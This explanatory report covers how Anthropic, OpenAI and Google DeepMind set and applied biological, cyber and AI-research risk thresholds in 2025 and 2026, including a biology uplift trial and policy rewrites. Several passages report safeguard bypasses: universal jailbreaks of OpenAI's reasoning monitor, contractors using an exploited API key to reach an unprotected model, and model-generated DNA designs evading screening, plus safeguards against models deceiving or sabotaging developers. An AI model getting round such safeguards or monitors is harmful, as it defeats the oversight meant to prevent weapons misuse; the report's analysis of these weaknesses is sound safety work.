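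Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even the attackers with basic training whom ASL-3 is meant to stop. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for instance as a red-teamer. The company manually vets customers who want an exemption from the classifiers, but it had in effect exempted a far larger group without checking them itself.

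Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises, and 62 from neither. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

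That conclusion is plausible, but the review was weakest for the 378 red-teaming conversations, where an attacker could most easily have hidden. If one of them was a real attempt, a random sample of 30 had about an 8% chance of including it.

Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it did not know about. In February 2026, it rated the risk of its models helping someone make a known chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". In August, it retroactively raised that rating to "low" because the earlier assessment had left out the contractor platforms.

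Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August disclosures moderately reassuring overall, because he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and Anthropic had revealed much that it did not have to. He added that this judgment assumed the company was not leaving out the worst. An outside audit could help settle whether it was. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust now has the power to demand one, but had not used it when the report came out.

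### Known misuse and theft

The search of the contractors' conversations found no clear attempt to misuse Anthropic's models for biological weapons. It is the most detailed evidence Anthropic has given on such misuse, but it covered only contractors, so it does not show whether Anthropic or OpenAI has stopped or missed a serious attempt by an ordinary user.

Anthropic has caught people misusing its models in other ways, including for espionage. All the cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The company found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which have additional safeguards against cyberattack. Most of the recent Sonnet and Opus models have ASL-3 protection, but their biological classifiers don't guard against hacking.

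Anthropic may also be less likely to notice biological misuse than it had planned. By February 2026, it had lowered the priority of its offline monitoring of conversations because it had not found the results "actionable enough".

Anthropic has also reported a security breach, though nobody took any model weights. In April 2026, an outsider told the company that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that gives software access to a model. They used the key to reach models they were not supposed to work with, including Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable. Mythos Preview was available this way for about two weeks without classifiers to block biological content. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it.

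In this incident, low-level access at a supplier was enough to get around the deployment safeguards, and Anthropic learned of this from someone else. The contractors only used the models, so the incident did not test the ASL-3 limits on copying weights.

### Why an absence of attacks proves little

If nobody has carried out a biological attack with help from a protected model since May 2025, that is only weak evidence that the safeguards work, because such attacks are rare anyway. In its February report, Anthropic noted that terrorists had seldom used chemical or biological weapons and had caused limited casualties when they did.

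Let λ be the average number of successful attacks a year that would happen if the safeguards were useless. The chance of seeing none in *T* years is then e^(−λ*T*). If the safeguards were perfect, the chance would be 1. Someone who begins by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should, after *T* years without an attack, put the probability that the safeguards work at

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−λ*T*))

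About a year and a half passed between the activation of ASL-3 and November 2026, so *T* is 1.5. Nobody knows λ, but the table shows the result for three invented values.

| Attacks a year if the safeguards are useless | Chance of seeing none in 18 months | Belief that the safeguards work, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (one in 10,000 years) | 99.985% | 50.004% |
| 0.01 (one in 100 years) | 98.5% | 50.4% |
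| 0.5 (one in two years) | 47% | 68% |

At the two lower rates, 18 months without a successful attack is very weak evidence that the safeguards work. Ruling out that they are useless with 95% confidence requires assuming that useless safeguards would have allowed about two successful attacks a year.

The contractor platforms, which lacked classifiers, probably had too few users to show whether classifiers prevent misuse. If one person in a million would seriously try to build a biological weapon, the expected number among 50,000 contractors is 0.05, which means a 95% chance that there were none. Among 100 million users, the expected number is 100. Tests in which skilled people deliberately attack the safeguards are therefore much more informative than a lack of incidents.

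### The release pause of November 2026

As its models improved, Anthropic kept using the same basic protections. In July 2026, it released Claude Opus 5 with the same ASL-3 protections as its predecessor and called the remaining chemical and biological risk "low but still not negligible".

By the end of November, Anthropic no longer thought its classifiers were good enough for its next models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes several steps the company had taken to slow down. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He said the pause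 had delayed some launches.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He described the delay as proactive and not a response to an incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic had also made its models harder to steal and was moving more than 100 additional staff from building models to safety and security work.

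In the passage on the release pause, Amodei did not specify which kinds of misuse the classifiers handled too poorly. The problem may have been cyberattacks more than biological misuse, so the pause is not evidence that the biological classifiers had got worse. The pause applied to new models, and customers could keep using the existing ones.

The pause shows that Anthropic's safeguards had fallen behind its models. In May 2025, the company had its classifiers ready before its tests required them. In February 2026, it still hoped its ASL-3 measures would remain sufficient, though it could not promise how well they would work against future attackers. Nine months later, it was holding back models because the classifiers were not ready.

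## June 2025 to late 2026: whether the biological thresholds had been crossed

When Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, it said it would keep testing the model and might return it to ASL-2. It has never published a conclusion. Opus 4 had not returned to ASL-2 by February 2026, when, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's most capable model with only ASL-2 protections was Claude Sonnet 4, which was weaker than Opus 4.

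Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that it has withdrawn a biological designation. Google DeepMind came closest to doing so. In August 2025, it could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its CBRN threshold, and in November it reported that the model had not. In September 2025, Anthropic was applying its biological classifiers only to the Opus 4 family, but by July 2026 it was also treating Claude Sonnet 4.6, from a less powerful line of models, as if that model had reached Anthropic's threshold.

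### The Active Site trial

The study most likely to settle the question was a laboratory trial that Anthropic supported. Anthropic's own laboratory pilot in 2024 had only eight participants, and other public studies of hands-on work were about as small. In September 2025, Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, alongside Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran the trial with funding from the Forum and Sentinel Bio. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

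The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were from biological fields, so the group resembled the people with basic training described in Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

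Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory, and their only instruction was safety training and four hours on how to use AI. They had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the safety classifiers turned off.

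Five tasks modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants began by showing that they could measure small volumes of liquid accurately. The three tasks in the core sequence were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing particles of a harmless virus. The fifth task was measuring RNA. The staff judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

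| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, all participants | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.60 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 1.02 to 1.60 |
| Core sequence, statistical model | | | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Typical task, statistical model | | | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

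The intervals for growing cells are rough calculations from the success rates. The last two rows come from a model that combines results from all five tasks. The researchers added this model because so few people had finished the harder tasks.

AI gave no detectable advantage on the core sequence, which was the main measure, but it seemed to help with smaller steps. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the statistical model, the chance that AI helps at all on a typical task is 85.5%.

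### How much uplift the trial leaves open

With only nine successes, the main comparison is very imprecise. The interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the observed rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

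The trial is better evidence about how often novices succeed with AI. Biology experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group, or about 21 people, would complete the core sequence, but only four did.

Anthropic's 2025 limit for acceptable risk was an uplift of 2.8×, which the company had originally derived for a real-world trial. Both estimates from the statistical model, and the upper ends of their intervals, are well below 2.8×. This suggests that the models of mid-2025, including Opus 4, did not yet help novices enough to reach the level of risk Anthropic considered unacceptable.

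The comparison is inexact because making a weapon takes more steps than the trial covered, and small gains can compound. If AI multiplied a novice's chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent steps, the total gain would be 1.42³, or about 2.9×. The model's estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32×, so the gains do not seem to have compounded in the trial.

This supports returning Opus 4 to ASL-2, but it may not be enough. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Some participants barely used the AI, and a determined attacker might learn to get more out of it.

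### Better answers but similar laboratory work

Novices gain much more from AI when the work is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices with and without AI on computer-based biology tests. Those with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and their accuracy was over 17%, compared with about 5% for those without it. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, above the expert average.

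Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between test scores and laboratory results. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. However, participants who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

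Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the AI group came to think the models had helped them less, while those in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Results for models already out of date

The trial's results came out nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4. By then, Anthropic's most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to a post for METR by one of its organisers (2026). Active Site gave participants GPT-5 when it came out, about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 for the final week.

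A developer usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but the trial took four people more than a year to organise and run. It cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for creating LAB-Bench, so the organiser thought a lack of skilled staff was a bigger obstacle than a lack of money.

The organiser's solution is to run such trials about twice a year and use them to check what the quicker tests mean. If a trial shows more danger than expected, the developer can tighten the safeguards on models it hosts, but that would not work for open-weight models. The organiser also advised companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because classifiers take months to develop.

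This is a good defence of what Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. By the same reasoning, a developer could relax its safeguards when a trial finds less danger than expected, but neither company withdrew a designation in response to this trial.

The organiser reported that the trial had led several experts to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts. They expected a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial to correspond to only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, and they saw laboratory skill as one of several obstacles.

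### Laboratory skill and materials

The results support sceptics who argue that a lack of physical skill and materials holds attackers back more than a lack of information does. About 95% of the AI group failed to complete the core sequence, even though Active Site gave them a laboratory and everything they needed. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps together, none of which the trial covered. The trial also used simplified versions of some tasks.

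But the skill barrier was lower than many had assumed. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher. Five of the 76 people in that group completed the whole core sequence without AI. They had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, whereas the attacker in Anthropic's 2025 policy has up to a year.

Getting correct information was also a larger obstacle than the sceptics imply. Participants struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A better model could remove that obstacle without improving anyone's physical skills. Hong and colleagues note that newer models built for biology already make fewer such errors.

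Anthropic argues that cheaper DNA synthesis, standard kits and easily available equipment have weakened the old barriers to getting materials. Anterola and colleagues note that some new systems connect AI to smart glasses and robots, which could also help people with the physical work. These are reasons to expect the barriers to fall, but neither source shows a novice getting past all of them.

The sceptics were probably right that most novices would fail with the models of mid-2025. The trial cannot show whether that is still true with late-2026 models. It also tested only novices, and trained scientists may benefit more because they can recognise a bad answer. The METR post calls for trials with experts, but experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

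### How "cannot rule out" became CB-1

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and replaced CBRN-3 with a threshold called CB-1, before anyone had settled whether Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3. Like CBRN-3, CB-1 concerns significant help for people with basic technical training, but it covers only known chemical and biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons.

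The wording of Anthropic's conclusions has changed gradually:

| Date | Model | Known weapons (CBRN-3, then CB-1) | New weapons (CB-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out | No such threshold yet |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | "Hard to be confident" | Not crossed |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed, but "a much less clear judgment" |
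| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as crossed, "difficult to say with full confidence" | Not crossed |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | "We judge" that it has the capability, but also "may cross" | Not crossed, with some uncertainty |

Only the September 2026 wording goes beyond precaution. In the summary of the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic says it judges the model to have CB-1 capabilities, which would be an affirmative designation. Later in the card, it repeats that it is hard to say whether a model passes the threshold, and it concludes from the automated tests only that this one may. The statement in the summary looks more like loose wording than a new finding.

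There is some new evidence. Anthropic still uses several of the tests it ran on Opus 4:

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | 83% | 80.2% | 81% |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | 72% | 87.2% | 87% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | About 35% | 59% | 58% |

The two newer models scored above 80% on both long-form tasks, which under Anthropic's 2025 rule would count as evidence that they had crossed the threshold. Anthropic now calls such a score a "benchmark of notable capability", which is a weaker claim.

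The DNA-screening test has become less reassuring. In 2025, no Claude model could produce a design that would work and evade screening. For seven of ten pathogens, Opus 5 produced viable designs that got past at least one screening method. Mythos 5.1 met all the test's criteria for only one pathogen, but Anthropic doubts that the test shows whether a design would work, and plans to stop using it.

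None of these tests measures how much a model helps a novice, and the Active Site trial showed that high test scores can overstate that help. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 5 because it considered Mythos 5 more capable overall. It supported the CB-1 decision by saying that Opus 5 was more capable than Sonnet 4.6 and similar models, which it had "conservatively treated" as having reached the threshold. This is weak evidence that Opus 5 reached the threshold, because those models may have been below it, and Opus 5 could be more capable than they were and still be below it.

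The current designations therefore rest partly on better test scores but mostly on habit. Anthropic defends the habit by writing that once the safeguards are in place, working out exactly whether a model has crossed the threshold is "less consequential". A company gains little from an expensive trial if it would keep the same safeguards whatever the result. But without such a trial, outsiders may never learn whether the first designation was necessary. Later accounts can also blur the difference between a precautionary designation and a confirmed crossing. Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4 as having "crossed" CB-1, with "precautionary" in brackets.

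### Why Anthropic says its models are below CB-2

In 2026, Anthropic focused mostly on the question of new weapons. In April, the CB-2 threshold covered significant help with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, given to groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that, "at face value", "many models already" gave significant help to people working on new weapons. Anthropic thought this literal reading missed the risk it was worried about and said it would probably revise the wording.

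By July, it had changed the test. A model now reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the rare experts whose absence is the main obstacle to developing a new weapon. In practice, the model would have to enable a well-resourced team to complete the whole process without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

The new definition is clearer, since the help a good search engine gives could count as "significant help", but it is also harder to meet. In June, Anthropic had written that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which comes close to the April definition. Anthropic may have been right to change a threshold that did not match the danger, but it did so when its models were already close to meeting the old wording.

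Anthropic's decision on Opus 5 relied on general weaknesses that the automated tests had missed. The model did about as well as Mythos 5 on several biology tests, including one in which it designed RNA sequences. In a separate experiment, Anthropic asked each model to plan a protein-design project and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and nothing in another, because it kept getting stuck checking its work. This evidence comes from only three runs.

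Anthropic involved more people in evaluating Mythos 5.1. Biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped them plan catastrophic scenarios, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means its insights are comparable to a world-leading expert's. In a defensive exercise, five teams, each with one biologist and specialist help in using AI, worked on protecting crops from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists.

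The expert teams did slightly better on average, but the graders could not reliably tell them from the generalist teams, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. That seems close to what CB-2 describes, although a crop-protection plan is far from a working weapon. No team worked without AI, so the exercise cannot show how much the model contributed to the generalists' success.

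Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, citing its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch, but it restricted the model's help with dual-use biology research, as it had for Mythos 5. Whether a model has crossed a threshold matters a great deal because safeguards can severely limit what users can do. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

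### OpenAI's designations after GPT-5

OpenAI, which had designated GPT-5 as High as a precaution, treated GPT-5.5 as High too in April 2026, while describing the biological uplift as "modest", according to Anterola and colleagues. By then, OpenAI was presenting its biological tests as a way to rule out Critical, the next level up. Like Anthropic, it had moved on to testing for the higher threshold without publicly establishing that its models had crossed the lower one.

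OpenAI makes firmer statements when it thinks the evidence supports them. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, states that the model "meets our Critical threshold" for cyberattack. OpenAI's designations of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 in biology were much more tentative.

### Why nobody has set a numerical threshold

A numerical estimate of the risk would make it harder to leave open whether the thresholds had been crossed. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to estimate the expected harm from biological attacks by multiplying the number of attempts each year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the casualties from a successful attack. In cybersecurity, researchers can check estimates like these against records of real attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that all three numbers have to come from expert judgement, and nobody can test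 the results against experience.

Anterola and colleagues concentrated on the chance of success. They divided an attack into stages, from choosing an agent to releasing it and avoiding detection. If an attacker must complete every stage, the overall chance is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

where each *p* is the chance of completing a stage after completing all the earlier ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice has a 40% chance of getting the planning right and a 5% chance of completing all the physical work. The overall chance is 2%. An AI model that made the planning perfect would raise this to 5%, but could not raise it further without helping with the physical work. This is the sceptics' argument in mathematical form.

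However, an attacker could complete some stages by more than one route. If three independent routes to obtaining materials each had a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Counting only one route would therefore understate the danger. Anterola and colleagues also expect better design tools and laboratory automation to make the physical stages easier over time.

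Developers would need a test to set a threshold that still separates strong models from weak ones, has been validated by outsiders and covers the whole process. Anterola and colleagues found no test that meets all three conditions. The Virology Capabilities Test meets the first two but covers only one stage. Anthropic's trials with people cover more of the process, but other groups cannot repeat them, and the results have been erratic. In trials that graded written protocols, uplift rose from 1.82× for Opus 4 to 1.97× for Opus 4.5, and then Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so these changes may be due to chance. The uplift figures are also not comparable with Opus 4's 2.53× in the acquisition-planning trial, which graded a different kind of work.

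Anterola and colleagues could therefore only describe what a threshold might look like. It would be crossed when experts' estimates, combined in a simulation that allows for uncertainty, put uplift above a set level such as 2×. Better planning alone would not count, because the uplift would have to come mainly from the stages hardest for an attacker, such as obtaining materials and preparing and releasing the agent. The Active Site trial now gives researchers a measured baseline for some of the laboratory work, but it deliberately left out acquiring materials and did not test the stages after producing a virus.

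## 2026: designations for cyberattack and AI research, and the rewritten policies

The 2025 designations concerned biological and related weapons, and nobody could test directly whether a model had made an attack with such weapons possible. Hacking is easier to test, because a working exploit proves that the model can write one. In February 2026, OpenAI designated a model High for cyberattack as a precaution. In April, Anthropic kept its most capable model off general release because of its hacking ability, although its policy had no threshold for cyberattack. In September, OpenAI designated another model Critical after that model had built working exploits. Both companies also decided that their policies needed rewriting.

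### OpenAI's first High designation for cyberattack

In November 2025, OpenAI found that its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below High for cyberattack, but expected capabilities to keep rising rapidly. On 5 February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High.

A model is High in this category if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many cyberattacks people can carry out. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do either, but could not rule it out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

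OpenAI had studied past attacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills. It chose a test for each skill and set a warning score for each test. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all three scores.

| Test | Skill | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking challenges | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Same as the newer model | Same as the older model |
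| CVE-Bench, real flaws in web applications | Working consistently | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range, attacks on simulated networks | Completing a whole operation | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

Only Cyber Range showed a clear improvement. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex had not been consistent enough for High. But on CVE-Bench, which OpenAI used to test consistency, the two models differed by about three successes in 102 attempts.

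A model passes a Cyber Range scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would pass about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81). Passing therefore shows that a model can carry out an attack, but not that it can do so reliably. The simulated networks also had no defenders to notice and interrupt an attack. OpenAI acknowledged the limits of its tests and considered high scores on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High designation.

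Irregular, an outside security company, found little sign that GPT-5.3-Codex was much better at cyberattack than earlier models. It solved 86% of Irregular's network attack challenges, 72% of its vulnerability challenges and 53% of its challenges on evading detection. GPT-5.2-thinking, which OpenAI had not designated for cyberattack, scored 100%, 80% and 53%, although Irregular ran it with different software. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every challenge in a harder set that simulates multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls the High rating "a conservative deployment posture", a description that also fits OpenAI's biological designations.

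OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks were similar to those for biology, but they blocked less because security staff use many of the same techniques as attackers. Any logged-in user could use the model's advanced hacking abilities by default, and only people who often used the riskier abilities had to verify their identity.

OpenAI also launched with known vulnerabilities in its safeguards. In 1,375 hours of testing on earlier Codex models, red-teamers found six complete universal jailbreaks of the reasoning monitor. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop one that worked on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests when it could try each request up to 200 times. OpenAI had patched all seven universal attacks that the institute reported on ChatGPT agent. This time, it decided that the six jailbreaks its red-teamers found did not justify delaying the release, because other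 safeguards remained, and it promised to fix the jailbreaks later.

### The complaint about misalignment safeguards

OpenAI's framework also links High cyber capability to safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceives its developers or sabotages their work during internal use. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. The accusation had legal weight because California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and violations can cost them millions of dollars.

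OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had read the documents, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

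OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense, since a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But OpenAI handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, yet it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes.

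Because of the second assumption, OpenAI did not have to show that it had safeguards it was still building. It was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it admitted that this would be inadequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use. In 2025, its designations had also matched the safeguards it had ready.

### Harder judgements about AI research

On 10 February, five days after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic reported similar difficulty with AI R&D-4, its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. At that level, its policy required ASL-3 security and a written case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

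Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold. But it repeated a warning from the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Because of this difficulty, it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5 to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the first report, on Opus 4.6, with the February statement.

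As it had with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic took a step required for models that cross a threshold without establishing that its model had crossed it. In the earlier case, it said it could not rule out the danger. This time it said the model was below the threshold, even though it was becoming less confident of this and its policy required it to show that a model was sufficiently far below.

The formal answer made little practical difference, because Anthropic already had ASL-3 security and was writing the report anyway. It would have mattered much more at AI R&D-5, which required security that Anthropic had not yet defined.

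OpenAI was still able to use objective tests for AI self-improvement. A model meets its High threshold in this category if it is equivalent to a good mid-career research engineer. One test uses 20 real problems, each of which had delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse on them than its predecessor, and OpenAI ruled out that the model had reached High.

### Anthropic's verdict on its old policy

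On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. In the announcement, it assessed what the old policy had achieved. Anthropic had hoped the policy would force the company to build safeguards, encourage rivals to adopt similar rules, create agreement about risks, and lead governments to help with protections that no company could provide alone.

Anthropic thought the first two hopes had largely come true. The policy had pushed it to develop its classifiers, and Anthropic had been able to apply ASL-3 alone and "at reasonable costs". OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and some companies had since built classifiers against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks.

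The third hope mostly failed. Anthropic had expected that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would help it persuade other companies and governments to act. It found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Neither quick tests nor slow laboratory trials had settled how dangerous its models were in biology.

A precautionary designation lets a company restrict its own model on the basis of doubt, but justifying restrictions on other companies' models takes evidence. This limitation was easy to overlook in 2025. Anthropic acknowledged that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry. It also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth over safety rules.

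The fourth hope concerned dangers that Anthropic's models did not yet pose. Anthropic warned that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for higher levels. RAND's top level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible" according to RAND and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

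### What replaced the old commitments

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans go into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that Anthropic says are not "hard commitments" and on which it grades its own progress. Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report on all its models, which must cover any gaps between its own protections and those it recommends for the industry. In some circumstances, outside experts must review a version of the report with few or no redactions.

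Anthropic must still address whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it no longer assigns the model an AI Safety Level as a result. The new policy puts more weight on an overall judgement of risk than the old one, which tied specific safeguards to that level.

The best argument for the change is that a promise the company cannot keep protects nobody. Anthropic had already narrowed its security standard eight days before relying on it, and had dropped its promise to define ASL-4 seven weeks before the definition was due. The reports and the roadmap have also been useful. A report in August 2026 revealed that for 11 months Anthropic's classifiers had not covered its contractors' conversations. The roadmap's results include an automated attacker that found better jailbreaks than the company's bug bounties had.

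However, a company can miss a public goal without breaking any rule, and is most likely to do so when the goal is expensive. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with releasing a model, and that companies write the standards by which they are judged. Anthropic's own account supports part of this criticism. The company says it kept the commitments it thought it could meet alone and moved the more ambitious ones into its recommendations for others.

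After readers questioned the wording of version 3.0, Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause development even when the policy did not require it. It later delayed a training run and paused releases in November. But these decisions were voluntary, and if Anthropic chooses not to pause, outsiders can no longer point to a rule that it has broken.

I think the loss was mainly at the higher levels, where Anthropic gave up a rule that might have forced it to stop if it could not protect a more dangerous model. Version 3.0 kept the protections for biology, so the rewrite made little immediate difference there.

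Google DeepMind also revised its framework in April 2026. Version 3.1 added a further set of levels, which it calls tracked capability levels.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under its new policy. Early signs of its strength worried the company enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before allowing widespread internal use. The model then proved able, without human help, to find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers.

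In April, Anthropic released the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive use, under a programme called Project Glasswing. It committed $100 million in usage credits to the programme. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities. This was far more direct evidence of a dangerous ability than any developer had published for a biological designation.

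Yet the restriction was not a designation. Anthropic stated in the model's system card that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy had thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated research, but none for cyberattack. Anthropic concluded under that policy that catastrophic risks remained low.

Anthropic had noticed a danger and responded to it, although its thresholds did not require it to. This is encouraging evidence of the company's willingness to act, but it casts doubt on its ability to list the important dangers in advance. The thresholds also did not determine when Anthropic could release such a model more widely. In June, Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant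 safeguards lifted, went only to trusted partners.

The new policy's threshold for AI research was also hard to apply. A model crosses it if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. In April, Anthropic clarified that this means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not just doubling researchers' productivity.

Doubling researchers' productivity can be very different from doubling the rate of progress. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of research effort multiplied by computing power. If computing power stayed the same, doubling researchers' productivity would multiply the rate of progress by only √2, or about 1.4. AI would have to make researchers four times as productive to double the rate of progress.

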